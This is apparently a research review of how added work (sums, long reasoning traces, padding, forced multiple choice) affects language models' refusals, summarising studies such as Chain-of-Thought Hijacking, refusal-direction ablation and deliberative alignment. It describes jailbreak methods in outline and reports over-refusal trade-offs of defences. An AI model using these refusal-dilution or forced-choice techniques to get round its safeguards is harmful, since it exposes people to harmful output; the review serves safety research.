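#### More work, but more refusals

*When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on harmful questions that required a choice, with no option to decline. In English, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 34.3% of them, and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 96.7%. Adding an option to decline cut these figures to 1.3% and 6.7%, although it made the questions slightly longer. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%.

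Changing the amount of work did not affect refusals as the resource account predicts. When Chen and colleagues stopped asking GPT-4o to explain its choice, it gave harmful answers about as often as before (30.0% against 31.0%, in Chinese). When they asked for more detailed work, many models refused more often, and the average attack success rate in Chinese fell by 21.4 percentage points. But the more detailed requests were also more openly harmful, which may be why the models refused them. The fall was much smaller on questions written by other AI models.

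#### Very easy sums

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models very easy sums with only wrong answers to choose from, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved every sum when the correct answer was available. When it was missing, Claude objected or gave the right answer 99% of the time if the prompt warned that this might happen, but only 0.1% of the time without the warning, even though the arithmetic was equally easy.

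They also gave three models 50 questions whose options were unsafe or plainly wrong. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models correctly refused to choose.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned that both options may be wrong | 98 | 94 | 100 |
| No warning | 88 | 80 | 96 |
| Told to choose anyway | 68 | 60 | 82 |

All three models refused less often when the instructions to choose an answer were stricter, though the questions were no harder. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at objecting. Góral and colleagues also found that models objected to the impossible sums far more often when they could reason in writing first. The resource account would predict this, but a model that writes out its reasoning also no longer has to reply with just a letter.

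### What each account predicts

If arithmetic uses up resources the model needs for assessing the request, harder sums should weaken refusals more. If it changes the model's aim instead, an easy sum should weaken them as much as a hard one, as long as both call for the same kind of answer.

| Change to the message | Resource account | Aim account |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers grow from one digit to ten | Fewer refusals | No further change |
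| User asks for nothing but the answers | Little change | Fewer refusals |
| User says that declining is fine | Little change | More refusals |

If mismatched generalisation is the cause, the effect should also depend on how unfamiliar the combination is, and suitable training should be able to remove it. Chen and colleagues tried such training on Llama-3.1-8B, using 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones paired with answers. On 60 new harmful questions, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 65% to zero, and it refused none of the harmless questions. An earlier version trained only on refusals had started to refuse harmless questions too.

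The training added no layers to Llama, so a fixed shortage of computation can't have caused the original failures. A defender of the resource explanation could reply that practice makes refusing less demanding, as it does with many human skills.

The prediction about difficulty is also uncertain. If one-digit and ten-digit sums are both easy for a model, the resource account predicts little difference in their effect on refusals. Harder arithmetic could also send a stronger signal about the kind of answer wanted, because a page of long sums may look more like an exam than a single short sum does.

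Both accounts could be partly right. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when they come alone, 80% when they come with an easy sum and 76% when they come with a hard one. The extra difficulty of the hard sum would then account for only 4 of the 19 percentage points lost. The other 15 could come from a change of aim, the extra text or the small load of the easy sum.

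## Does a long stretch of harmless reasoning weaken the signal to refuse?

A reasoning model that works through a page of sums before turning to a harmful request writes a lot of harmless text first. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that such text weakens refusals, an effect they call refusal dilution. In their account, the words of a harmful request push the model's activations along the refusal direction, and harmless words pull them back. After thousands of tokens of puzzle-solving, they argue, the harmful words get only a small share of the model's attention, and the signal becomes too weak to trigger a refusal.

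This is a kind of resource account, because an attention head's weights always sum to one. But it implies that the difficulty of the arithmetic matters only by changing how much text the model writes. Emura and Sugawara's longest sums took about 270 digits to write out, whereas Zhao and colleagues studied stretches of 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. If dilution is the whole explanation, a few short sums should hardly affect refusals.

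### Do models refuse less when they reason for longer?

Zhao and colleagues began with a pilot on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, using 100 harmful requests. The model complied with 27% of the requests when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason at length. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

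However, the pilot contained no puzzles or sums, so it presumably tested longer reasoning about the harmful request itself rather than unrelated work beforehand. The extended condition also changed the prompt to encourage step-by-step reasoning. This implies that there is something to work out, which could push the model towards answering regardless of the length of its trace. The rise from 27% to 51% is better evidence because the researchers seem to have changed only the trace there.

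Some other models behave differently from s1-32B. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. They stopped the reasoning at the limit, or prompted the model to continue if it finished early. Refusal rates for plainly worded harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them throughout.

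*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found a pattern closer to the pilot's in three DeepSeek-R1 models. The models gave fewer and fewer harmful answers to one collection of requests as the cap on reasoning fell from 1,024 tokens to single digits, and they gave the fewest with no reasoning at all. Wu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 models, so the disagreement may come from the requests or the scoring. Some of it may also come from differences below 100 tokens, a range Wu and colleagues did not test.

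#### Effort and length

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues combined 100 harmful requests with long puzzles, and each of four leading models of 2025 gave harmful answers to at least 94% of the requests. They had refined the prompts to produce harmful answers as well as long reasoning, so the success rates can't isolate the effect of length.

They also ran the attack on GPT-5-mini at three settings of reasoning effort, with 50 requests. It succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. If more effort meant longer reasoning, and longer reasoning weakened refusals, the success rate should have risen with effort. It didn't rise steadily, but the highest and lowest rates differ by only four requests, which is well within chance, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

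Zhao and colleagues take the result as a sign that effort and the observable length of reasoning are related but distinct. According to OpenAI's documentation, the effort setting controls how many reasoning tokens the model produces, but Zhao and colleagues don't report the token counts. Without those counts, the results can't show whether GPT-5-mini's refusals depend on the length of its reasoning.

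### The refusal component

Zhao and colleagues looked for dilution inside Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. They found a refusal direction at layer 25 and checked that the model's behaviour depends on it. Removing the direction from the activations raised the rate of harmful answers from 11% to 91%. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%.

They then measured the refusal component, which is how far the activations at one token point along this direction:

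*R* = *h* · *v*

Here *h* is the list of activations at the last token the model has read, and *v* is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of one. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (5, 10), then *R* = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If *h* changes to (5, 5), *R* falls to 7.

The researchers combined the same puzzle with harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests in a simple disguise. They measured the component after 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000, 31,000 and 47,000 tokens of puzzle-solving. It fell as the reasoning grew longer for both kinds of harmful request, mostly in the later layers, but barely changed for harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker version of the same trend from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

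The comparison with harmless requests makes a general drift in the activations a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out. The component depends on the size of the activations as well as their direction. If all activations shrank by half, a component of 20 would lose 10 while a component of 2 would lose only 1, so the harmless requests would look stable. Cosine similarity, which Epifantsev and colleagues used in their multiple-choice study, avoids this problem because it ignores size.

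### Does attention move away from the request?

Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the fall is that the model attends less to the harmful request. To test this, they added up the attention weights *α* that each head gives to the tokens of the harmful request, *H*, and divided the total by the weight it gives to the tokens of the puzzle question, *P*:

attention ratio = Σ*α*(tokens in *H*) / Σ*α*(tokens in *P*)

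The average ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a drop of about a sixth.

The formula leaves out the tokens of the model's own reasoning, which limits what the ratio can show about dilution. When reasoning tokens take up more of a head's attention, the shares left for the request and the puzzle question shrink in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. The table shows this with invented weights.

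| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning, simple dilution | Long reasoning, attention also shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the harmful request | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Weight on the puzzle question | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Weight on everything else | 0.762 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| Attention ratio | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

In the middle column, the request receives half as much attention as before, but the ratio is unchanged. The measured fall in the ratio must therefore have a cause other than extra tokens taking a share of the attention. Perhaps the heads attend more to the puzzle as reasoning about it accumulates, which would be closer to cross talk or a change of aim than to a shortage. Distance could also be responsible, because longer reasoning puts the whole prompt further back and attention scores can depend on how far away a token is.

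Zhao and colleagues also mapped Qwen3-14B's attention in ten examples. As the model began its harmful answer, most of its attention went to the puzzle reasoning and little to the request. Simple dilution would produce this pattern, but the paper shows no comparable maps for refusals.

#### Switching off attention heads

To find the heads responsible, the researchers selected the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer. In their graphs, switching off six of these heads at a time lowered the refusal component more than switching off six random heads did, and selected heads in earlier layers had a larger effect than those in later ones.

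The result is good evidence that these heads help produce the refusal component, but weaker evidence that long reasoning reduces the component through them. A more direct test would restore these heads' attention to the request in a long trace to its level in a short one, then check whether the component recovers. Zhao and colleagues also measured only the component in these tests, so they did not establish whether switching off the heads makes the model refuse less.

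### Is it the work or the text?

How Zhao and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning matters a lot for the question about arithmetic. They had Qwen3-14B solve the puzzle in full, producing a 47,000-token trace. They then cut tokens from the middle to make shorter versions, and recorded the model's activations as it read each version.

So the model did no more puzzle-solving in the 47,000-token condition than in the 1,000-token one, and only had more text to read. Every version ends with the same words, so the fall in the refusal component can't come from what the model had just read. But this design can't show that doing the reasoning uses up something the model needs in order to refuse.

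It also can't show that length alone is enough, because the added text was always puzzle-solving. A control for this would put equally long text with nothing to solve, such as pages from a novel, in the same position. If refusals fell just as much with the novel, length would be the cause, but if they fell only with the puzzle reasoning, its content would matter. If they fell further when the model had to produce the reasoning itself instead of reading it, that would be evidence that doing the reasoning weakens refusals.

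#### What neutral text does in other tasks

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) ran a control of this kind for finding information. Small open models had to report a four-digit code from a long text, and Liu changed only the text around the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the surrounding text was similar sentences about other codes, including some that gave a different value for the code it had to report.

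Across five models, the attention left on the correct code explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the drop in performance, while length explained only 2% to 8%. The relationship also had a threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B's attention to the code could fall by about half with almost no harm, but beyond that the model failed abruptly. The attention ratio for refusals is a different measure, but if refusing has a similar threshold, a fall of a sixth in that ratio might not affect refusals.

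Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning tasks. They added 30,000 irrelevant tokens to general knowledge questions. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 questions word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the added tokens were blank spaces, or when the researchers prevented the model from attending to the added text, leaving only the distance it created.

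When Liu repeated the hiding method on the code task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, but it did not fall when the same text was left visible. Liu suggests that the hidden text leaves a gap unlike anything in the model's training. On general knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space cut the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. A control for refusals should therefore use ordinary, visible text. Judging whether a request is harmful may be more like reasoning than like finding a code, so Liu's reassuring result might not apply to refusals.

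#### A harmful request inside a book

One experiment comes close to the missing control. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* placed plainly worded harmful requests inside harmless text from books, then added a neutral instruction to describe the procedure. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. At the longest length, eleven models still responded safely at least 96% of the time. Much of the drop in the average came from Gemini-3-flash, which fell to 55%.

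These texts were longer than the longest trace in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, yet most models' refusal rates hardly changed. If refusals usually depended on the harmful words' share of the text, the rates should have dropped much more.

But the scoring may hide some of the effect. It counted any response that didn't fully carry out the harmful request as safe, even if the model had failed to find the request. In a harmless version of the test, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% as the text grew to 64,000 tokens. The models also read the book as part of the prompt, and they might respond differently to reasoning they had written themselves.

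Other studies have found larger effects from text that contained no puzzle. In *LongSafety* (2025), Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the accompanying text grew. The effect differed between models, though, and the text's relevance seemed to matter more than its length. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that even meaningless filler could change how often models complied. Compliance rose and fell as the text grew, and most of the effect appeared when the prompt also contained a malicious instruction.

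### Can one measurement explain the behaviour?

Even if harmless reasoning reliably lowers the refusal component, the model might still refuse. Removing the refusal direction altogether made Qwen3-14B comply with most harmful requests, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a partial drop of the size they observed has the same effect.

The researchers also measured the component early, at the end of the puzzle-solving. In the full traces, Qwen3-14B then went on to reason about the request, but they left that part out. The signal may well be weak when the model has just finished a puzzle, and it could recover once the model turns to the request.

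They also compared the component in successful and failed attacks, but they measured it at the last token of the complete answer. By then the text already contained either a refusal or a harmful answer, so a difference would not show that the component could be used to predict the outcome beforehand.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it throughout the reasoning trace. In models with poor safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose early, stayed high for most of the trace, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. A measurement in the middle of the trace would therefore have predicted refusals from models that went on to comply.

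Gradual dilution doesn't predict such a late, sudden drop. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that reduce refusal. Switching off some of them brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. But their prompts contained no long puzzles, so both processes could exist. They also found that cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which agrees with the pilot on s1-32B.

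The written reasoning can also support a refusal when the internal signal weakens. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) shifted the activations of a small DeepSeek reasoning model away from refusal and tested it on 100 harmful requests it normally refused. The model complied with 39% of the requests when they kept its original reasoning, and with 94% when it could write new reasoning under the same shift. The original reasoning apparently preserved many refusals, at least in this model.

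Puzzle-solving gives a model no reasons to refuse, so a reasoning trace full of it may offer no support for refusing until the model considers the request. However, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the model's eventual choice can already be largely predicted when the trace begins, which would leave less for later text to change.

### When longer text leads to more refusals

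In Hadeliya and colleagues' experiments with AI agents, random padding made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more often and Grok 4 Fast less often. This contradicts the simplest version of dilution, in which refusals become rarer as harmless text accumulates. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals fell slightly at first, then rose sharply as the text approached the model's maximum input length. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals didn't rise steadily either, since it refused less often with 800,000 tokens than with 200,000.

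The agents had to carry out tasks with simulated tools, such as a search engine. Hadeliya and colleagues chose the easiest versions of these tasks, with hints and detailed instructions, so that the agents could complete them when there was no padding.

Even so, the changes in GPT-4.1-nano's and Grok's refusals are not reliable measures of safety, because both models also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. Grok also made much less progress on harmful tasks once the padding passed 50,000 tokens. It refused less often without becoming more useful to someone who wanted to do harm, perhaps because it could no longer follow the task.

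GPT-4.1-nano's rise may have little to do with recognising harm either. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked models questions based on false assumptions. As the surrounding text grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's refusal rate on these questions rose from 0% to 89.6%. Models can apparently become more reluctant to answer in general when a text is very long.

Such general reluctance could hide dilution. Suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones when the text is short, but 60% of both when it is long. It refuses more harmful requests than before, but its refusals no longer depend on whether a request is harmful. The signal of harm could therefore weaken while the refusal rate rises, and an experimenter would need to test harmless requests at every length to notice.

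The position and content of the padding mattered as well as its length. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok got worse at harmful tasks sooner when the padding came after the task description than when it came before. GPT-4.1-nano also did worst when the padding described other tasks it was supposed to ignore, and best when the padding was unrelated fiction. These scores measure progress on the tasks, not refusals, but they fit Liu's finding that competing material does more damage than neutral text of the same length.

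## Does refusing need reasoning that other work could crowd out?

The resource account assumes that a model has to reason before it refuses. If a model can recognise a harmful request just by reading it, arithmetic has little reasoning to crowd out. Researchers have tested this assumption by looking for when reasoning models settle on a refusal, and by checking whether they refuse more reliably when they reason for longer.

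### Predicting a refusal from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora studied four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). They used 2,500 harmful requests designed to get past safety training and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. They recorded each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning trace, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those activations whether the model would eventually refuse.

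They scored the probe by AUROC, which is the probability that it rates refusal as more likely for a random request the model went on to refuse than for a random request it went on to answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. A similar probe that was given only the token the model had written, and not the model's activations, scored 0.50 to 0.60.

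Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points along the prompt. The probes predicted the outcome poorly for most of the prompt, then improved sharply near the end. Most of the information about the outcome therefore forms as the model finishes reading, before it writes any sums.

This doesn't prove that the model has already decided, because an outcome can be predictable and still depend on later reasoning. The probe may also be detecting the type of request, since models refuse some types far more often than others. Ri and colleagues also point out that some requests are so clear-cut that a model doesn't need to reason about them. They therefore tested whether the later reasoning changes the outcome.

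### How much changes after the opening?

For each request, they had the model write eight reasoning traces, cut each one short at several points, and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. If *q* is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, then

continuation variance = average of 4*q*(1 − *q*).

If all eight answers are refusals, or none are, the value is 0. Seven refusals and one harmful answer give 0.44, and an even split gives 1. If a coin toss decided each answer, the average would be 0.875. With only the first fifth of the trace, the average was below 0.2 in all four models. Because any mix of refusals and harmful answers gives at least 0.44, more than half of the shortened traces must have produced the same outcome all eight times.

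However, the measure only shows whether answers from the same opening agree with each other, not whether they agree with the answers from the full trace. If a trace led to eight refusals when cut at a fifth of its length and eight harmful answers when complete, it would score 0 both times.

A second test partly fills this gap. Ri and colleagues had three other models label each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one swing between refusal and compliance. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings made no significant difference to the answers, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers were already going one way. The swings that did make a difference nearly always moved the answers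 in the same direction as the text.

Activations from traces that ended in refusal were easiest to tell apart from those that ended in compliance at the beginning and end of the trace, and hardest in the middle. A weak refusal signal halfway through a trace, like the one that the idea of refusal dilution is based on, may therefore predict poorly whether the model will refuse.

#### When the trace decides

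Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested how much the outcome depends on the trace, using 1,946 clearly harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five traces and gave five answers after each. The researchers compared the spread of harmfulness scores across all 25 answers with the spread among answers that shared a trace. If one trace always led to a refusal (scored 0) and another always led to a full answer (scored 1), the standard deviation would be 0.5 across both traces but 0 within each.

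Holding the reasoning trace fixed greatly reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003. For requests that the model might either refuse or comply with, the outcome depended mostly on which trace it wrote.

Deciding whether to refuse need not involve much deliberation. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 requests whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning trace, and had the model restart its reasoning after the first sentence, after the second, and so on. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence was often enough to settle the outcome. For one request about identity theft, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average harmfulness scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same sentences had a similar effect on a second model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually over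 the trace.

The two papers agree that the last part of a trace usually changes little. They seem to disagree about whether the outcome is already fixed when the trace begins, but they looked at different requests. Ri and colleagues averaged over a large collection, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the requests on which a model was most inconsistent. A probe can predict most outcomes and still fail on those inconsistent requests. If arithmetic crowds out safety reasoning, the effect should therefore be largest for borderline requests, and larger in GPT-OSS-20B than in a distilled model whose outcome is settled in one sentence.

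### Do models refuse less without reasoning?

The simplest way to test whether refusing needs reasoning is to switch reasoning off. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each request with reasoning and 32 without. Whether the model mostly answered or mostly refused stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed, reasoning mostly made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both.

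So if arithmetic displaced the reasoning of the first three models, they might refuse more often. GPT-OSS-20B fits the resource account better, because it gives more harmful answers when it can't reason. But it also refuses fewer harmless requests without reasoning, so its reasoning seems to make it more cautious in general rather than better at recognising harm.

Tests of larger models found small differences between having reasoning on and off. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to four models in both modes. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model declined in its own words.

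| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 67.0 |

The largest difference is three prompts, although a test of this size could miss a real difference of several points. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons for longer, slightly raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests, from 98.45% to 99.06% for Claude Opus 4.1 and from 96.88% to 97.67% for Claude Opus 4. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that the later Claude Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests more often with extended thinking, though it refused only 0.23% of them overall.

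If switching off reasoning lowers a model's score on ordinary harmful requests by a point or less, a second task that displaces only some of that reasoning shouldn't lower it much more. The drop could still be larger, because a model with reasoning switched off is working in a mode its developers trained it for. A model in reasoning mode may rely on its trace to decide whether to refuse, and may do worse when the trace is full of arithmetic.

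### The case that reasoning helps

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some safety failures to models having to respond instantly, without enough time to reason through difficult cases. The resource account relies on the same assumption. To create the training data, OpenAI gave a reasoning model the relevant safety policies along with each request and collected its reasoning and answers. It then removed the policies from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, so that the model learned to recall the policies itself. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a scoring model that could see the policies.

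OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted attacks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. This suggests better judgement and not just more caution. But o1 differed from those models in its training as well as in its use of reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from reasoning at the time of the request.

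Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the model the same and varied how much it reasoned. In one test, they had 40 people try to get o1-preview to break its policies at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four.

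| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The model was clearly weakest at the lowest reasoning level. It also resisted a collection of 35 known attacks better when it reasoned more. But an automated attacker that could freely reword harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a reworded request may no longer clearly break the policy, however long the model thinks.

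More reasoning helped most when the rule was clear. In some of these tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a planted instruction to give a wrong answer. With enough reasoning, the attacks almost always failed. Wu and colleagues later found the same contrast in open models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Their prompts told the model not to follow instructions in the data, which gave it a written rule to check. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed across the same range of budgets. Reasoning seems to help a model more with applying a written rule than with judging whether a request is harmful.

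*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. A second task that crowds out reasoning would therefore do little to weaken a poorly trained model's refusals.

#### Too little reasoning, or too much of the wrong kind

Two other results from Zaremba and colleagues are more directly relevant to crowding out. In the first, attacks on o1-mini succeeded considerably more often when a prompt made the model reason less, but o1-preview was less affected. This fits the idea that refusing needs some reasoning, at least in o1-mini.

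In the second, Zaremba and colleagues looked at the 5% of cases in which a model reasoned for an unusually long time. At every level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in these cases than in typical ones. They suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops. They add that their automated attacker sometimes distracted the model with work unrelated to its policies, which is close to the effect arithmetic would have under the resource account. But they don't report how often this worked, and a confusing prompt could cause both the long reasoning and the mistake.

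Deliberative alignment can also leave refusals unreliable even without a second task. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on reasoning traces from stronger models, then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try drew safe answers more than half the time. The activations behind unsafe answers were more like the original model's, which suggests that the training had not fully replaced the original behavior. A small disturbance, from arithmetic or anything else, could most easily change the outcome on requests where a model's answers already vary between safe and unsafe.

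### Should safety reasoning grow with the request?

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, argue that a more complex request needs more reasoning about safety. In their simplified mathematical model, a prompt is the average of one harmful idea *c*₀ and *k* harmless ones:

*x* = (*c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ) / (*k* + 1).

The harmful idea makes up half of the prompt when there is one harmless idea, but only a tenth when there are nine. In this model, which averages the ideas in a prompt, the number of safety reasoning steps needed to refuse provably grows at least in proportion to *k*, the number of harmless ideas. If sums count as harmless ideas, refusing would take more safety reasoning when the prompt includes a page of them. Real models don't necessarily average ideas, though.

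They also measured how much of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning concerned safety, using attack prompts at three levels of complexity.

| Complexity | Average reasoning tokens | Safety share in refusals | Safety share in harmful answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| 2 | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| 3 | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

If refusals had traces of average length, they contained roughly 200, 300 and 270 tokens of safety reasoning at the three levels. The share of safety reasoning therefore fell because the rest of the trace grew, although it looks as if other reasoning crowded it out. The same estimate for harmful answers is about 100, 130 and 70 tokens, so the amount fell below its starting level only in those answers, and only at the highest level. Causation could also run the other way, because a model that is heading for a refusal will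 write more about safety. The more complex prompts also included disguised requests, which mixes the effect of complexity with that of concealment, as in the attack studies that combined several tasks.

RAPO (Risk-Aware Preference Optimization) trains a model to begin its reasoning trace with a paragraph about safety. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for matching the depth of that paragraph to the complexity of the request, and separately for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On the WildJailbreak attack prompts, the attack success rate fell from 62.3% to 7.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 68.7% to 5.6% for a small DeepSeek model. The Qwen3 model also answered fewer harmless requests that sounded suspicious, down from 99.2% to 90.4%.

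Matching the depth to the request may not be the main reason for these gains. In Qwen3-1.7B, the attack success rate was 36.1% after the model learned to begin with a safety paragraph. Rewarding only the right depth lowered it to 34.4%, rewarding only the right final answer to 22.3%, and rewarding both to 15.8%.

Ri and colleagues retrained their four models with RAPO and tested them on harder prompts. The table gives percentages before and after the training.

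| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 → 34.7 | 6.0 → 35.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 → 17.7 | 21.2 → 49.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 → 55.4 | 38.5 → 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 → 44.0 | 44.9 → 67.5 |

Two models became safer but refused many more harmless requests, and the other two got worse on both measures. Ri and colleagues had to adapt the method for the second pair, which may have contributed. But they also tested eight other defences, and none of the nine improved both measures in any of the four models. Three of the defences add safety checks or reminders while the model is reasoning. One of these cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's harmful answers from 70.6% to 38.0% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 43.5%. The reminders also made swings in the reasoning rarer, so they seem to have pushed the model towards refusing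 rather than given it more to think about.

### Before, around or after the request

None of these experiments paired a harmful request with plain arithmetic, so the predictions below are inferences. They depend on when the model settles on its answer.

If the model settles on refusing or complying as it finishes reading the prompt, sums placed before the request should have little effect, because the request is the last thing it reads. Sums placed after the request should have more effect, because the model then reads digits last and may begin its reasoning trace with the addition. In a distilled model, where the first sentence of the trace can settle the outcome, an opening about addition could replace one that would have led to a refusal. Easy sums could do this as well as hard ones. The effect might still be small, since the model can attend to the request from any later point in the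 text.

If the model has to reason about the request, the order of the tasks matters more. A model that takes the tasks in the order they appear would do any sums that precede the request before reasoning about it, and if its trace has a limit, it would have fewer tokens left for that reasoning. If the request came first, the model would reason about it before the sums used any tokens.

| Position of the sums | Model settles while reading | Model must reason about the request |
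|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Smaller effect | Larger effect |
| After the request | Larger effect | Smaller effect |

If sums come both before and after the request, either account could predict a drop in refusals. Mixing the sums into the request's wording would be even less informative, because it would also make the request harder to read. For a chat model that writes no reasoning trace, only the middle column applies.

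The second pattern seems most likely in GPT-OSS-20B, and only if the arithmetic leaves less reasoning for the request. The model should then refuse fewer harmless requests too, as it does when it can't reason at all. If arithmetic made Qwen3-8B refuse less, a loss of safety reasoning would be an unlikely cause, because that model tends to refuse more when its reasoning is switched off.

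## How could the effect of arithmetic on refusals be measured?

The missing experiment would pair plainly worded requests with plain sums and change one thing at a time. An experimenter could build it from public collections of requests and a program that generates additions. The hard parts are keeping everything else the same and scoring answers that mix two tasks.

### Five versions of each request

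The experiment needs three kinds of request. Harmful requests show whether arithmetic makes a model less safe. Harmless requests that sound risky show whether arithmetic changes how often the model refuses when it shouldn't. An example from the OR-Bench collection is how to "create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank". Borderline requests, on which developers might reasonably disagree, leave the most room for refusal rates to rise or fall.

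For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Til Jordan screened six models on ten public collections of requests. These collections could supply all three kinds of request. StrongREJECT, HarmBench and the harmful part of JailbreakBench together contain 601 distinct harmful requests. OR-Bench and FalseReject each contain more than a thousand harmless requests that sound risky, and PHTest contains 1,149 requests labelled "controversial".

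The experimenter would send every request in five versions.

| Version | Added text | Instruction | Compare with | Isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | None | | |
| Neutral text | Ordinary prose | Ignore it | Alone | Length |
| Ignored sums | Easy sums | Ignore them | Neutral text | Clutter |
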